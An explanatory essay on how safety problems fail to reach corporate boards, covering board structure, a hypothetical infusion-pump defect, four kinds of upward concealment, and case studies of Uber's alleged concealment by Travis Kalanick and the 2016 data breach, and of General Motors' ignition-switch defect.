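# How executives have kept safety problems from their boards, and what this predicts for AI developers

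## How safety problems are supposed to reach a board

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss, and approves the largest decisions, but it does not run the company from day to day. Most of what directors know about the company's dangers comes from the executives they supervise. In several well-known corporate disasters, the directors learned of a serious problem years after employees had found it. This dependence now matters at AI developers too, where the board is often the last internal check on executives who want to release a risky system.

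### What a board does

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board and lets the board delegate work to committees. A committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject, such as the accounts or executives' pay, and can exercise much of the board's authority over it. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

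Directors work part-time. Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that surveys the large American companies in the S&P 500, found that the average board had 10.7 members and met 7.1 times in the year, or about once every seven weeks. Roughly a third of boards met five times or fewer. Every board had committees for audit, pay and the nomination of directors, but only 15% had one for environment, health and safety, and 11% had one for risk. These low figures don't prove neglect, since a bank has few physical hazards and an audit committee can also oversee safety.

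An outside director is a board member whom the company does not employ. Stock exchanges use a stricter category, the independent director. Under the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules (NYSE, 2026), a director counts as independent only if the board decides that he or she has no material relationship with the company, whether directly or through another organisation. A partner in the company's law firm could be an outside director and still fail that test. Listed companies must normally have a majority of independent directors, and in practice the share is much higher. Spencer Stuart put it at 86%. On 65% of boards the chief executive was the only director who was not independent, and therefore the only one with daily knowledge of the business. At 39% of the companies the chief executive also chaired the board.

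Directors' independence counts for less when one person can replace them. Voting control means holding enough votes to choose or remove directors, often through shares that carry extra votes. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director without giving a reason, although they usually need one if the company elects its directors in staggered groups. A board's job includes deciding whether to dismiss the founder, but a founder with voting control can remove the directors. Under NYSE rules, a company does not need a majority of independent directors if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. These rules do not apply to companies that have not listed their shares.

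Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. Nobody may sit permanently on both. Only the supervisory board can appoint and dismiss managers, according to the Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025), and in many large companies employees' representatives hold half of its seats. By law, the managers must report to the supervisory board on the course of business at least every quarter, and they must tell its chair about other important events. Any single member of the supervisory board can demand a further report to the whole board. Formally, this is a stronger right to information than most American directors have, and the employees' representatives may also hear things from other workers. But the managers write the reports, and a member has to suspect something before demanding another one.

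### One defect on its way up

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which drip a drug into a hospital patient's vein at a set rate. An engineer cuts the power to forty pumps and restores it, and two restart at ten times the set rate. The engineer writes that two of forty pumps failed after a power cut and that the fault could kill a patient.

The news could stop with the engineer, who may suspect the test equipment or may not want to be the person who delays the launch. If the engineer only mentions the problem in the corridor, nobody else has a written record to act on.

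The engineer's manager has a launch date to meet and twenty other open faults. Asking for more tests is a sensible response to two failures, and the manager may see no reason to alarm anyone while they run. So the manager writes a summary for the review committee: "intermittent restart fault, cause under investigation." The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the patient's death.

In a company like this one, a review committee of staff from engineering, quality and finance sorts faults by severity and frequency. No director sits on it. Working from the manager's one line, the members give the fault a middle rating. The rating determines who is told next, and a fault with a middle rating is reported no higher than a vice-president. The members could also postpone the decision until next month because they lack data, or each could assume that another department is handling the fault.

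Meanwhile the legal department hears from a hospital where a patient received an overdose. The lawyers settle the claim on their own authority, as they can for any claim below a certain sum, and keep the file confidential for ordinary professional reasons. They don't know what caused the injury, and the engineers who know about the cause don't know that anyone was injured. Unless somebody connects the two, neither department can report the whole problem upward.

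A chief executive who has been properly briefed on a safety problem may still not tell the board. The chief executive may want to wait until there is a remedy to announce with it, may think the matter is in hand and too technical for directors, or may not want to raise it just before a share sale. The chief executive may also simply decide to hide it. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside the chief executive's office, because in each case the board isn't told.

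The remaining route is the board's papers. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) put the average set of papers for a meeting at 220 pages. Anecdotally, directors spend about four hours reading them, or a little over a minute a page. Some 54% of the people surveyed agreed that the key messages were buried, and the pump could appear only as a line in a table deep in the papers. An executive usually sponsors each paper and answers for its content. One participant in the research described a governance team that collected the papers without reviewing them and left the checking to sponsors, who generally lacked the time.

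These figures should be discounted somewhat, because they come from guidance that a British professional body produced with Board Intelligence, a firm that sells help with board papers, and they rest partly on organisations that chose to assess themselves. In the United States, half of organisations had heard the complaint about length from their directors within two years, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026), though Board Intelligence was also involved in that research. Comsure Group's *The blockers of board effectiveness* gives a more relevant figure, reporting that 42% of respondents thought management was not upfront enough about bad news in its briefing notes. This measures what respondents suspected, since nobody can count the bad news that never reached the board.

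News of the pump problem passes through five handovers between the engineer and the directors. If each handover had an 80% chance of passing on the serious part, and the chances were independent, the board would hear it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). At 90%, the board would hear it 59% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show how a company can fail to inform its board even when each person is fairly reliable. Real handovers are not independent. If staff believe that the chief executive punishes bad news, all five handovers become less reliable.

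Employees have few ways to bypass the reporting chain. US securities rules, which the NYSE manual repeats, require a listed company's audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. The rules do not require that channel to cover safety concerns, such as an engineer's worry about drug doses, although a company can choose to include them.

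### Four ways to leave a board uninformed

In each version of the pump story, the directors end up ignorant of the problem, but people keep them ignorant in very different ways. "Upward concealment" here means any process, deliberate or not, by which people lower in a company keep bad news from those above them. There are four kinds.

The chief executive might tell the directors that all forty pumps restarted correctly. That is a false statement.

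Or the chief executive might report that thirty-eight of forty pumps passed the restart test, and leave out what the other two did. This is a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads because of what it omits. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about what companies tell investors. Macquarie owned a business that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. When the company later announced a drop in storage contracts, its share price fell 41%. The court held unanimously that, under the anti-fraud rule at issue, investors could sue over a half-truth but not over a "pure omission", where the speaker says nothing and the silence carries no special meaning.

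A deliberate omission is a decision not to tell the board something, as when a chief executive knows about a problem with the pumps and removes the item from the board papers. The Macquarie ruling does not excuse this, because it concerns one securities rule, not what executives owe their directors. Keeping the board informed is part of an executive's job, so an omission can be good grounds for dismissal even if it gives investors no claim under that rule.

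Non-escalation is the failure to pass a known problem to the next level. It involves no false statement and often no intent to hide the problem. For example, a manager might wait for more tests before reporting a fault, or a committee might rate it as moderate and not report it further. The chief executive may then tell the board, and believe, that there are no serious safety problems.

Blame falls differently in each case. If someone knowingly made a false statement, the case for dismissal, and perhaps for prosecution, is fairly simple. A half-truth leaves room for argument about what the speaker thought the listener needed to know. When a problem is never escalated, no one person's conduct may look very bad on its own, even if patients have died. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers and employees report to them, which helps a board that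 heard a convincing lie. It less clearly helps directors who read "thirty-eight of forty" and never asked about the other two, and Delaware's courts have developed a separate duty of oversight that boards can breach by ignoring warnings.

The remedies differ even more. To catch false statements, a board needs some way to check them, such as the raw test results or an outside expert who answers to the directors. Half-truths are the only form that a director can expose on the spot by asking a good question. To learn of a problem that someone is deliberately omitting, the board needs a reporting route that bypasses that person. These remedies do little about non-escalation if the engineer's manager sincerely thinks the fault is minor, because people use a special route only for problems they recognise as serious. In that case, it helps to have a written rule that a named person must report any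 fault capable of killing a patient to the board within days, however rarely the fault occurs.

A board that misjudges what went wrong can therefore try to fix the wrong problem. It may dismiss a chief executive who really did not know, and the successor will inherit the same review committee. It is also hard to establish what happened, because the people involved have reasons to favour one account. An executive facing a lawsuit would rather appear ignorant than dishonest, and a company may prefer blaming one person to admitting that its whole system for handling faults does not work.

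### Four companies and four explanations

Benchmark, an investor in the ride-hailing company Uber, sued in 2017, alleging that chief executive Travis Kalanick had concealed misconduct and mismanagement while gaining the right to fill three more board seats. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution to the legal level only during them. Theranos, a start-up with former cabinet secretaries on its board, promised investors and patients blood tests that its machine could not reliably perform.

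Each company provides the strongest evidence for a different explanation of why boards don't learn about safety problems. The first is that the chief executive knows about the problem and deceives the directors. The second is that bad news gets lost on its way up through a large organisation's committees and divided responsibilities, without anyone deciding to hide it. The third is that nobody dares question the targets, so employees hide their failure to meet them from their superiors. The fourth is that the directors could have learned of the problem but did not ask.

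These explanations can all be true of the same company. A chief executive who reacts badly to bad news will have managers who soften it, and an incurious board gives neither of them a reason to change. The disagreement is over which cause matters most, and the answer affects which remedies would work. If the main cause is deceit at the top, a new chief executive should make a large difference to what the board hears. If bad news gets lost lower in the organisation, the new chief executive will be as badly informed as the old one. If an impossible target is to blame, the concealment should continue as long as the target does, whoever is in charge. And if the directors are the main problem, better reports will not help much until someone on the board starts asking about them.

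## Chief executives who keep their boards uninformed, as alleged at Uber

Deceit by the chief executive is the simplest of the four explanations, because only one person has to keep quiet. The chief executive usually sets the agenda for board meetings with the chair, unless one person holds both jobs. Almost everyone who knows about a problem works for the chief executive. If a vice-president hides a fault, another vice-president may bring it up. But few people can tell what the chief executive has left out of the board's papers, and speaking up could harm their careers.

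The chief executive also gains the most from silence. News of a scandal can end the chief executive's job, and until the directors hear it, they will probably keep approving what the chief executive proposes. Some chief executives can use the delay to change who sits on the board, so the directors who eventually judge them may owe them their seats. Elizabeth Holmes did not need to do this at Theranos because she had voting control of the company.

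Benchmark, a venture capital firm, alleged in court that Travis Kalanick had kept Uber's board uninformed. Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), filed in Delaware on 10 August, accused him of fraud and of breaching his duties to Uber's shareholders. Benchmark held about 13% of the company's shares and 20% of the votes, and had the right to name one director, a seat its partner Bill Gurley held in 2016. Kalanick held about 10% of the shares and 16% of the votes, so he needed other shareholders' consent to enlarge the board. The complaint gives one side's version, and much of it rests on press reports and filings from another lawsuit.

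### Otto and the three new seats

In early 2016 Uber was preparing to buy Otto, a self-driving vehicle startup. Otto's founder, Anthony Levandowski, had recently left Google's self-driving car division, now called Waymo, and might have taken Google's files. In early March Uber hired Stroz Friedberg, a forensic firm, to find out whether he had. Stroz interviewed Levandowski and four colleagues who had also worked at Google, and searched their computers and other devices.

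Around 11 March, Levandowski told Kalanick and others at Uber that he had found five discs of Google information in his possession. This is the best-supported allegation in the complaint, because Benchmark took it from a written answer that Uber gave in a later lawsuit.

The purchase, at an estimated cost of $680 million, went to Uber's board in April, and the merger agreements are dated 11 April. Stroz produced interim findings the same month. According to Benchmark, Kalanick repeatedly told Gurley and other directors that buying Otto and employing Levandowski would transform Uber's business, but did not mention the discs or pass on the interim findings. If so, the directors heard the case for the deal without the best-known reason to fear a lawsuit over it.

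On about 23 May, an Uber officer asked the directors and several large investors to approve changes to the company's charter and its main shareholders' voting agreement. The changes raised the number of voting directors from eight to eleven and obliged the shareholders to elect whomever Kalanick named to the three new seats. Benchmark signed as a shareholder on about 1 June, and Gurley signed as a director. Benchmark believes the changes would have failed without its votes.

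By Benchmark's own account, Kalanick and his allies already controlled the class of shares that chose four of the eight directors (one of whom had to be independent), and he held a fifth seat as chief executive. But he had no seat that he could keep if he lost that job or fell out with his allies. The new agreement gave him three such seats. When investors pressed him to resign on 20 June 2017, he had to give up the chief executive's seat. About two days later, he appointed himself to one of the new seats.

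Stroz finished its report on 5 August 2016, before the first stage of the purchase closed. Benchmark believes that Kalanick knew what was in it and decided on his own not to tell the board. The report came two months after the vote, so withholding it can't have won him the seats, although it may have denied the directors a last chance to stop the deal. Only the discs and the interim findings are relevant to the vote. The complaint does not describe those findings, and it alleges that Kalanick knew of them "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client thinks something is true but does not know it first-hand. It also offers no direct evidence that he wanted the seats as protection against a scandal. A founder whose company is growing fast may ask for more control simply because investors are likely to agree.

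Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before he left. Uber kept him on until 26 May, eleven days after a judge ordered the company to obtain his cooperation or dismiss him. Benchmark argued that Uber could have reduced or avoided the risks of this lawsuit if Kalanick had told the directors a year earlier what he apparently knew.

### What else Kalanick allegedly hid

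The complaint lists several other matters that Kalanick allegedly knew about before the June 2016 vote. One concerned a passenger whose Uber driver raped her in India in 2014. The driver received a life sentence. The woman later alleged in her own lawsuit that Eric Alexander, who ran Uber's business in Asia, had obtained her medical records and shown them to Kalanick and another executive, Emil Michael. She said the men had speculated that she had invented the attack and was working with a rival company. Alexander allegedly kept the records for about a year.

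Benchmark also cited Greyball, a tool that Uber used from at least 2014 in places where the authorities had banned or resisted its service. The tool identified users who were probably police or city officials and showed them phantom cars or none, so they could not catch Uber's drivers. Benchmark also cited a visit that Kalanick and other executives made to an escort bar in Seoul in mid-2014. A female manager complained to the human resources department about the visit.

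The last matter was sexual harassment and discrimination at Uber. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote in a blog post that her manager had harassed her, and that the personnel department had been indifferent to her complaints or retaliated against her for them. Her post spread quickly, and Uber hired the former US Attorney General Eric Holder and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. Their inquiry took more than three months and involved over 200 interviews and 3 million documents. Shortly before it ended, Michael resigned and Uber fired Alexander. The company also fired 20 other employees for harassment, discrimination and other inappropriate behaviour.

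On 13 June 2017 Uber published Covington's twelve pages of recommendations but not the findings behind them. The first recommendation was to review Kalanick's responsibilities and give some of them to other people. *Read Benchmark's Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It's Suing Former CEO* (Marinova, 2017) reproduces a letter in which Benchmark told Uber's staff that its representatives on the board had read the full report but most employees had not had the chance. Benchmark called the report more than "hard-hitting". Without the findings, outsiders can't check how much Covington blamed Kalanick and how much it blamed a personnel department that, on Fowler's account, did not act on complaints. If the department was the main problem, the case also fits the explanation that organisations lose bad news on its way up.

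Most of what Benchmark listed is legal or ethical misconduct rather than physical danger, so the Uber case is limited evidence about how executives handle safety problems. The attack in India was a safety matter, but it was already public, and Kalanick allegedly hid how executives had treated the victim's records. Kalanick had also allegedly taken part in much of the misconduct, so he had personal reasons to hide it. A chief executive who learns of a dangerous flaw in a product may have had no part in causing it, and so may have less to fear from telling the board, although the cost of a recall or a delayed launch could still be reason enough to keep quiet.

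### Kalanick's reply and the end of the suit

Kalanick's lawyers told the court that the fraud claim was "a fabrication", according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a 'Fabrication'* (2017). They said that Benchmark had known about all the events on which it based the claim. They also said that Kalanick had resigned under duress, after Benchmark's partners came to his hotel room in Chicago less than two weeks after his mother's funeral, brought a draft resignation letter and told him he had hours to sign it. They argued that the voting agreement required the parties to arbitrate disputes like this one.

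Benchmark had a lot of money and some control at stake. Kalanick's lawyers said its original $12 million investment was by then worth more than $7 billion. Benchmark argued in its complaint that the new seats had weakened its right to name a director, since that director would now be one of eleven, and that Kalanick's continued presence threatened the value of its shares. Marinova reported that the day after Benchmark sued, a group of other shareholders asked it to give up its place on the board and sell most of its shares.

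The more damaging criticism is that Benchmark had a director on the board and could have investigated. The firm conceded in its letter to staff that a better question might be why it hadn't acted sooner. Directors could already see some of what it complained about. The passenger in India first sued Uber in January 2015, and any director could have asked how the company had handled her case. Benchmark also complained in its letter that Uber had gone more than two years without a chief financial officer, which every director must have known. Otto was a very young company whose founder had just left a competitor, so directors asked to approve such a large purchase had good reason to ask what the checks on him had found. Benchmark had also publicly supported Kalanick for some time, while its stake in Uber became enormously valuable.

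This criticism applies less to the discs. A director could hardly have known to ask about them, and a question about the checks would have gone to Kalanick, who could have answered with another half-truth. But the criticism still weakens the claim that he alone kept the board ignorant.

No court decided who was right. At the end of August 2017 a Delaware judge put the suit on hold and sent the dispute to arbitration. Benchmark dropped the suit in January 2018, when the Japanese company SoftBank completed a large investment in Uber.

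### The 2016 data breach

The evidence is much better for a data breach five months after the vote, because prosecutors had to prove what happened to a jury. On 14 November 2016 Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have found a "major vulnerability". Hackers had broken into a private store of Uber's software code, found the keys to Uber's cloud storage there, and downloaded the personal data of about 57 million people. Bloomberg Law's *Uber CEO Testifies Ex-Security Chief Misled Him on 2016 Hack* (2022) reported that 50 million were customers and 7 million were drivers. The data included about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

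The timing was terrible for Uber because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was still investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker had taken drivers' data in a very similar way. Sullivan had testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's data security ten days before the email arrived.

Kalanick heard about the new breach almost at once. According to an FBI agent's affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020), Sullivan first texted him at about 1.28 in the morning of 15 November. The two then spoke for about five minutes, and Kalanick replied in writing at 1.38. They were already discussing whether Uber could treat the incident as a "bug bounty", a reward that companies pay to outside researchers who report security flaws. Daily Journal's *FBI agent details communication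 between Uber executives over breach* (2022) reported trial testimony that Kalanick's early messages asked Sullivan to work out how severe the exposure was, to be confident that a bug bounty was a suitable way to handle it, and to document everything tightly. Those aren't obviously the instructions of someone planning a cover-up, but they show that he knew about the bug bounty plan, which became a cover-up.

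The hackers wanted a six-figure sum, but Uber's bounties normally went no higher than $10,000. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin on 8 December, before it knew who they were. In return, they signed an agreement that barred them from disclosing the breach and falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified that he had pointed out the error and that Sullivan had told him the wording would stay. Another of Sullivan's subordinates testified that Sullivan had said, "This can't get out." The trial judge, William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described this evidence in his *Order Denying Motion for Judgment of Acquittal and New Trial* (2023).

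Sullivan's lawyers, Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds (2023), argued in *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan* that there was no cover-up, since 31 employees had known about the breach and Sullivan had never told any of them to conceal it. They also said that he had kept Kalanick constantly informed and that Kalanick had approved the payment. Their evidence for the approval includes notes of what Sullivan said in 2017, when he had good reason to share the blame. But the FBI also concluded that Kalanick knew the details of the breach, including the theft of the licence numbers. Prosecution and defence disagreed about a great deal, so their agreement that Kalanick knew is strong evidence.

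Most of the 31 employees worked on the security team, and the others included two in-house lawyers and three communications staff. The FBI affidavit says that Kalanick and Sullivan were the only senior managers who knew the details at the time. A colleague who worked on a letter asking the FTC to close its investigation testified that Sullivan approved it without telling her there had been another breach, Courthouse News reported. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan also did not tell Uber's general counsel, its chief lawyer. The general counsel is one of the few executives who might have gone to the directors independently. That left Kalanick to tell the board, and he was apparently the only director who knew.

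In 2017 several of Uber's other directors set up a Special Matters Committee to examine Kalanick's management. The board learned of the breach through that investigation, many months after Kalanick had. The committee interviewed Sullivan, who said, according to lawyers' notes quoted by Cariello and colleagues, that the legal department was responsible for deciding whether Uber had to report the breach.

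Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, also got an incomplete account at first. After arriving in September 2017, he asked Sullivan about an incident he had heard of. Sullivan's staff drafted a summary, which said that the hackers had reached "potentially all rider and driver data" and still had Uber's data when they made contact. Sullivan changed "potentially all" to "some" and cut the admission that the hackers had taken anything, according to the FBI affidavit. He also wrote that his team had told the hacker it would pay only if he signed in his real name, although Uber had paid weeks before it identified anyone.

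McKeown says that Sullivan falsely told Khosrowshahi that no data had been downloaded. But in the passages of the email that Courthouse News quoted from the trial, Sullivan wrote that an outsider "gained access" to the data and did not mention whether any was downloaded. Khosrowshahi testified that the email was "either incomplete or misleading" and that he didn't know which Sullivan had intended. Sullivan seems to have lied about the payment and deliberately left out information about the theft. The email also omitted the $100,000 and the number of people affected.

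Khosrowshahi forwarded the email to the committee's lawyers, believing it to be complete. He then noticed that it did not match the committee's own account, and he had Uber hire an outside firm to establish which was correct. On 21 November 2017 Uber disclosed the breach to the public and fired Sullivan and Clark. As the deceit explanation predicts, Uber's board learned more within about three months of getting a new chief executive. But a subordinate of the old chief executive nearly misled the new one as well. Khosrowshahi found out because he compared the email with the account the directors had gathered separately.

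A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing the hackers' felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. Judge Orrick seems to have had some doubts about the prosecution's account. He had counted the agreement with the hackers among the key pieces of evidence when he refused a new trial, but at sentencing, according to Cariello and colleagues, he remarked that the idea of the agreement as an act of cover-up "doesn't really fly".

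On appeal, Sullivan argued that he could not have caused Uber to hide the breach from the FTC, because he had told Uber's chief executive about it. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions. It denied a rehearing that November, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

Many people in the security industry think Sullivan took the blame for decisions that Kalanick had tacitly approved, as Greig reported in *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. The charges against Sullivan concerned what he kept from the government, so the jury did not have to decide whether Kalanick should have told the board.

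## Organisations that lose bad news before it reaches the top, as at General Motors

At General Motors (GM), the chief executive seems to have known little more than the board, whereas Kalanick allegedly knew things that Uber's directors did not. GM engineers knew by 2004 that some of the company's small cars could stall, and by 2011 staff suspected that the same fault was stopping airbags from inflating. Mary Barra, who became chief executive on 15 January 2014, heard about the defect on 31 January, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. The directors heard in February. If those dates are right, nobody at the top had to lie to the board, because the news had got lost among the engineers, committees and lawyers below.

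Most of the evidence comes from an inquiry that GM's board commissioned in March 2014. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, led it. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the US Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. The team copied top executives' hard drives and checked employees' accounts against the documents and one another.

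### A switch that turned off the airbags

A car's engine runs when the ignition key is in the "run" position. In the "accessory" position, only things like the radio have power. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the spring inside the switch that helps hold the key in place was too weak, so a driver's knee or a bump in the road could turn the key from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes. The airbags also lost power, so they would not inflate in a crash.

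Rodney O'Neal, chief executive of the supplier, Delphi, explained the weak spring at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). He said that a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had wanted a key that turned smoothly, like a European car's, and that this required a softer spring. Delphi had also drawn up a version with a stronger spring in 2001, and O'Neal thought the difference in cost would have been insignificant. According to Valukas, DeGiorgio alone approved a switch far below GM's specification, and the people who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013.

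Counts of the deaths differ mainly because people counted different things. In 2014 GM put the number at 13 or more. The family of a victim who died in the back seat of a Cobalt in Wisconsin told a senator's staff that GM left her out because that seat had no airbag that could have failed. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran GM's compensation fund, accepted claims for back-seat passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, whether or not the driver had been drunk or speeding. The fund had approved 23 death claims at an early stage, according to *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), a ruling that dismissed a shareholders' suit against GM's directors. The final number was 124, according to *Anton valukas gm report earnings*, an online copy of an encyclopedia article. In June 2014 Representative Diana DeGette had suggested there could be up to 100 deaths,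 according to *Lawmakers put GM boss on hot seat* (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2014).

The fund's total is probably the best available estimate of how many deaths the switch contributed to, although Feinberg asked for less proof than a court would. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, gave a much larger number, 2,004, in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). It counted every death and injury claim that GM had reported to its regulator for the recalled models through 2013. Many of those crashes may have had nothing to do with the switch.

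### What the engineers knew

An engineer opened a file on the Cobalt's stalling in November 2004 and classified the problem as a matter of customer convenience. Valukas told the senators that one committee after another accepted this label. The label mattered because GM was supposed to fix a safety problem whatever the cost. To fix an inconvenience, engineers had to show that the fix would solve the problem completely and was worth the money.

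One committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, was well placed to see that the label was wrong. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explained that it brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that they could recognise when a fault in one part affected another. In March 2005 its members received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. That September a team of engineers considered a new switch and rejected it because it cost too much and would not save enough on warranty repairs. Barra (2014), in *GM CEO Mary Barra's Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings*, said the inquiry had found no trade-off between safety and cost. That is true only in the sense that the engineers weighing the cost had not classed the switch as a safety problem.

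Members of these committees told Valukas they had not known that the airbags would fail in "accessory", and that they would have acted differently if they had. They might have said this even if it were false, but GM was fairly open about the stalling, which suggests that they did not know. In February 2005 it warned dealers about the problem and asked them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. In June a GM spokesman told *The New York Times* that a stalled Cobalt was "still controllable". Staff who knew that a stall also disabled the airbags would have had good reason to say less.

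Their view of stalling is harder to defend. Engineers wrongly believed that drivers could still steer without power steering, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The Center for Auto Safety pointed out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a 1976 court case over whether a fault that stopped its cars was a safety defect. Barra told the senators that carmakers generally had not treated stalling alone as a safety problem at the time. Senator Edward Markey said that people at a 2004 meeting between GM and the US Transportation Department had agreed it was not necessarily a safety problem.

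In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger spring but did not change the part number. Investigators later noticed that the accident data were very different for cars from model year 2008 onwards, but they could not see why, because GM's records showed the same switch in all the cars. DeGiorgio may not have been trying to hide anything by keeping the number. O'Neal said that only around 40% of the roughly 120,000 engineering changes at Delphi in 2013 came with a new part number. But DeGiorgio, an engineer far below the chief executive, later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch, which was false and delayed them further.

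By then someone outside GM had found the cause. In October 2006 two teenagers died when a Cobalt ran off a road in Wisconsin. Keith Young, a state trooper, worked out that the ignition had moved from "run" to "accessory" and disabled the airbags. GM had his report by February 2007, and a paralegal sent a copy to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Valukas told the Senate committee that nobody in GM's legal department opened it again until about March 2014. GM staff had begun to notice in 2007 that Cobalt airbags were failing, and they spent years looking for a cause that was already in the company's files.

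The way GM stored information made the connection harder to find. According to Glasscock, the database for its reports to NHTSA sorted problems into 24 vehicle systems, which did not include the ignition switch. In its report on the Wisconsin crash, GM listed the component involved as "unknown".

NHTSA also had Young's report, and its own contractors had linked the switch to the airbags in two fatal Cobalt crashes. It considered the airbag failures in 2007 and again in 2010, and both times decided it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. A regulator has no obvious reason to hide a carmaker's defect, so NHTSA's failure is good evidence that an organisation can have the decisive fact without anyone recognising it. The comparison makes GM's failure look a little more excusable than it was, because GM had designed the car and had much more information about it.

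### What the lawyers knew

From 2010 the clearest warnings came from GM's outside lawyers. That October they told the company that a court might award punitive damages over the Cobalt, meaning money awarded on top of compensation to punish the company. When Senator Claire McCaskill questioned Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel, she listed further warnings from July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013. Millikin confirmed that the board had not known about them.

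At GM, the size of a settlement determined how far up the company a legal case went. According to Glasscock, a weekly meeting of lawyers known as the Roundtable approved settlements of between $100,000 and $1.5 million, and a second committee met monthly to approve those of up to $5 million. Only larger settlements needed Millikin's approval. Settlement size is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is, because compensation depends partly on the victim's lost earnings. A cheap car popular with teenagers could kill several people without producing a claim above $5 million.

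The limit mattered in the case that finally exposed the switch, brought by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in 2010. The family's expert took apart and compared switches from different years, and in April 2013 he established that GM had changed the part in 2006. In May the law firm King & Spalding told GM that a jury would almost "certainly" find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled for $5 million, the most its lawyers could pay without asking Millikin. A fixed limit gives lawyers an easy way to keep an embarrassing case from their boss, but the two sides may simply have agreed on a round number, and Glasscock did not say which happened.

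Millikin told the senators that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February 2014. He also said that his lawyers, including some of those he dismissed over the Cobalt, had often brought him other safety concerns. So employees could reach the general counsel, but he heard only about the cases they thought deserved his attention.

The argument that GM merely lost the news is weakest for these last years. In 2005 the engineers may not have understood what they had found. By 2011 staff knew that airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be the cause. Millikin conceded that his department had enough information to act from April 2013, yet GM did not issue the recall for another ten months. The problem reached a senior recall committee by the end of that year, but its members had further questions about the cause and which cars were affected. Wanting better data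 was reasonable, but people were still driving the cars.

The changes at the top of GM are stronger evidence for the argument. GM went bankrupt in 2009 and sold most of its business to a new company with a reconstituted board. Daniel Akerson ran that company from September 2010 until January 2014. If an earlier chief executive had been hiding the defect, the new board or Akerson's arrival should have exposed it, as Khosrowshahi's arrival helped to do at Uber. Neither did. Barra heard about the defect roughly two weeks after she took over, but the recall committee had already taken up the matter under Akerson, so the news would probably have reached the top whoever was chief executive.

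### What reached the board

Valukas found that no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety. No rule required GM's engineers or lawyers to report serious defects to the directors, who rarely discussed individual recalls. The board's reports on litigation did not mention the ignition switch or the airbags.

The directors did receive a lot of other material. According to the shareholders who sued them, it included customers' complaint letters, the warranty cost of each vehicle and surveys comparing customer satisfaction at GM and other carmakers. A director could have read all of this carefully and still had no reason to ask about a switch.

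The board had tried to improve how news of risks reached it. In August 2010 it created a Finance and Risk Committee, which had to review how such news moved between departments and up to the directors. The committee was also responsible for cash flow, tax planning, insurance, employee benefits and foreign exchange. In October the board added the post of chief risk officer. Grant Fitz, who took the job in November, had already told the committee that GM lacked "a consistent and structured approach" to managing important risks. He planned for the most serious risks to go straight to the board or one of its committees.

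Fitz's system dealt with broad categories of risk. He listed the top 25 and put particular people in charge of them. One category was quality, which he defined as major or chronic product problems that "result in a large product recall", costs and bad publicity. Taken literally, the definition covered a defect only once GM had recalled the cars, so it was of little use for finding defects that had not yet led to a recall. In March 2012 the committee's papers listed incidents that killed or injured customers among the events that could expose GM to risk. The entry for action required from management or the board was "none". The next month another of GM's outside law firms, Eckert Seamans, connected the switch with the airbags in a report to the legal department.

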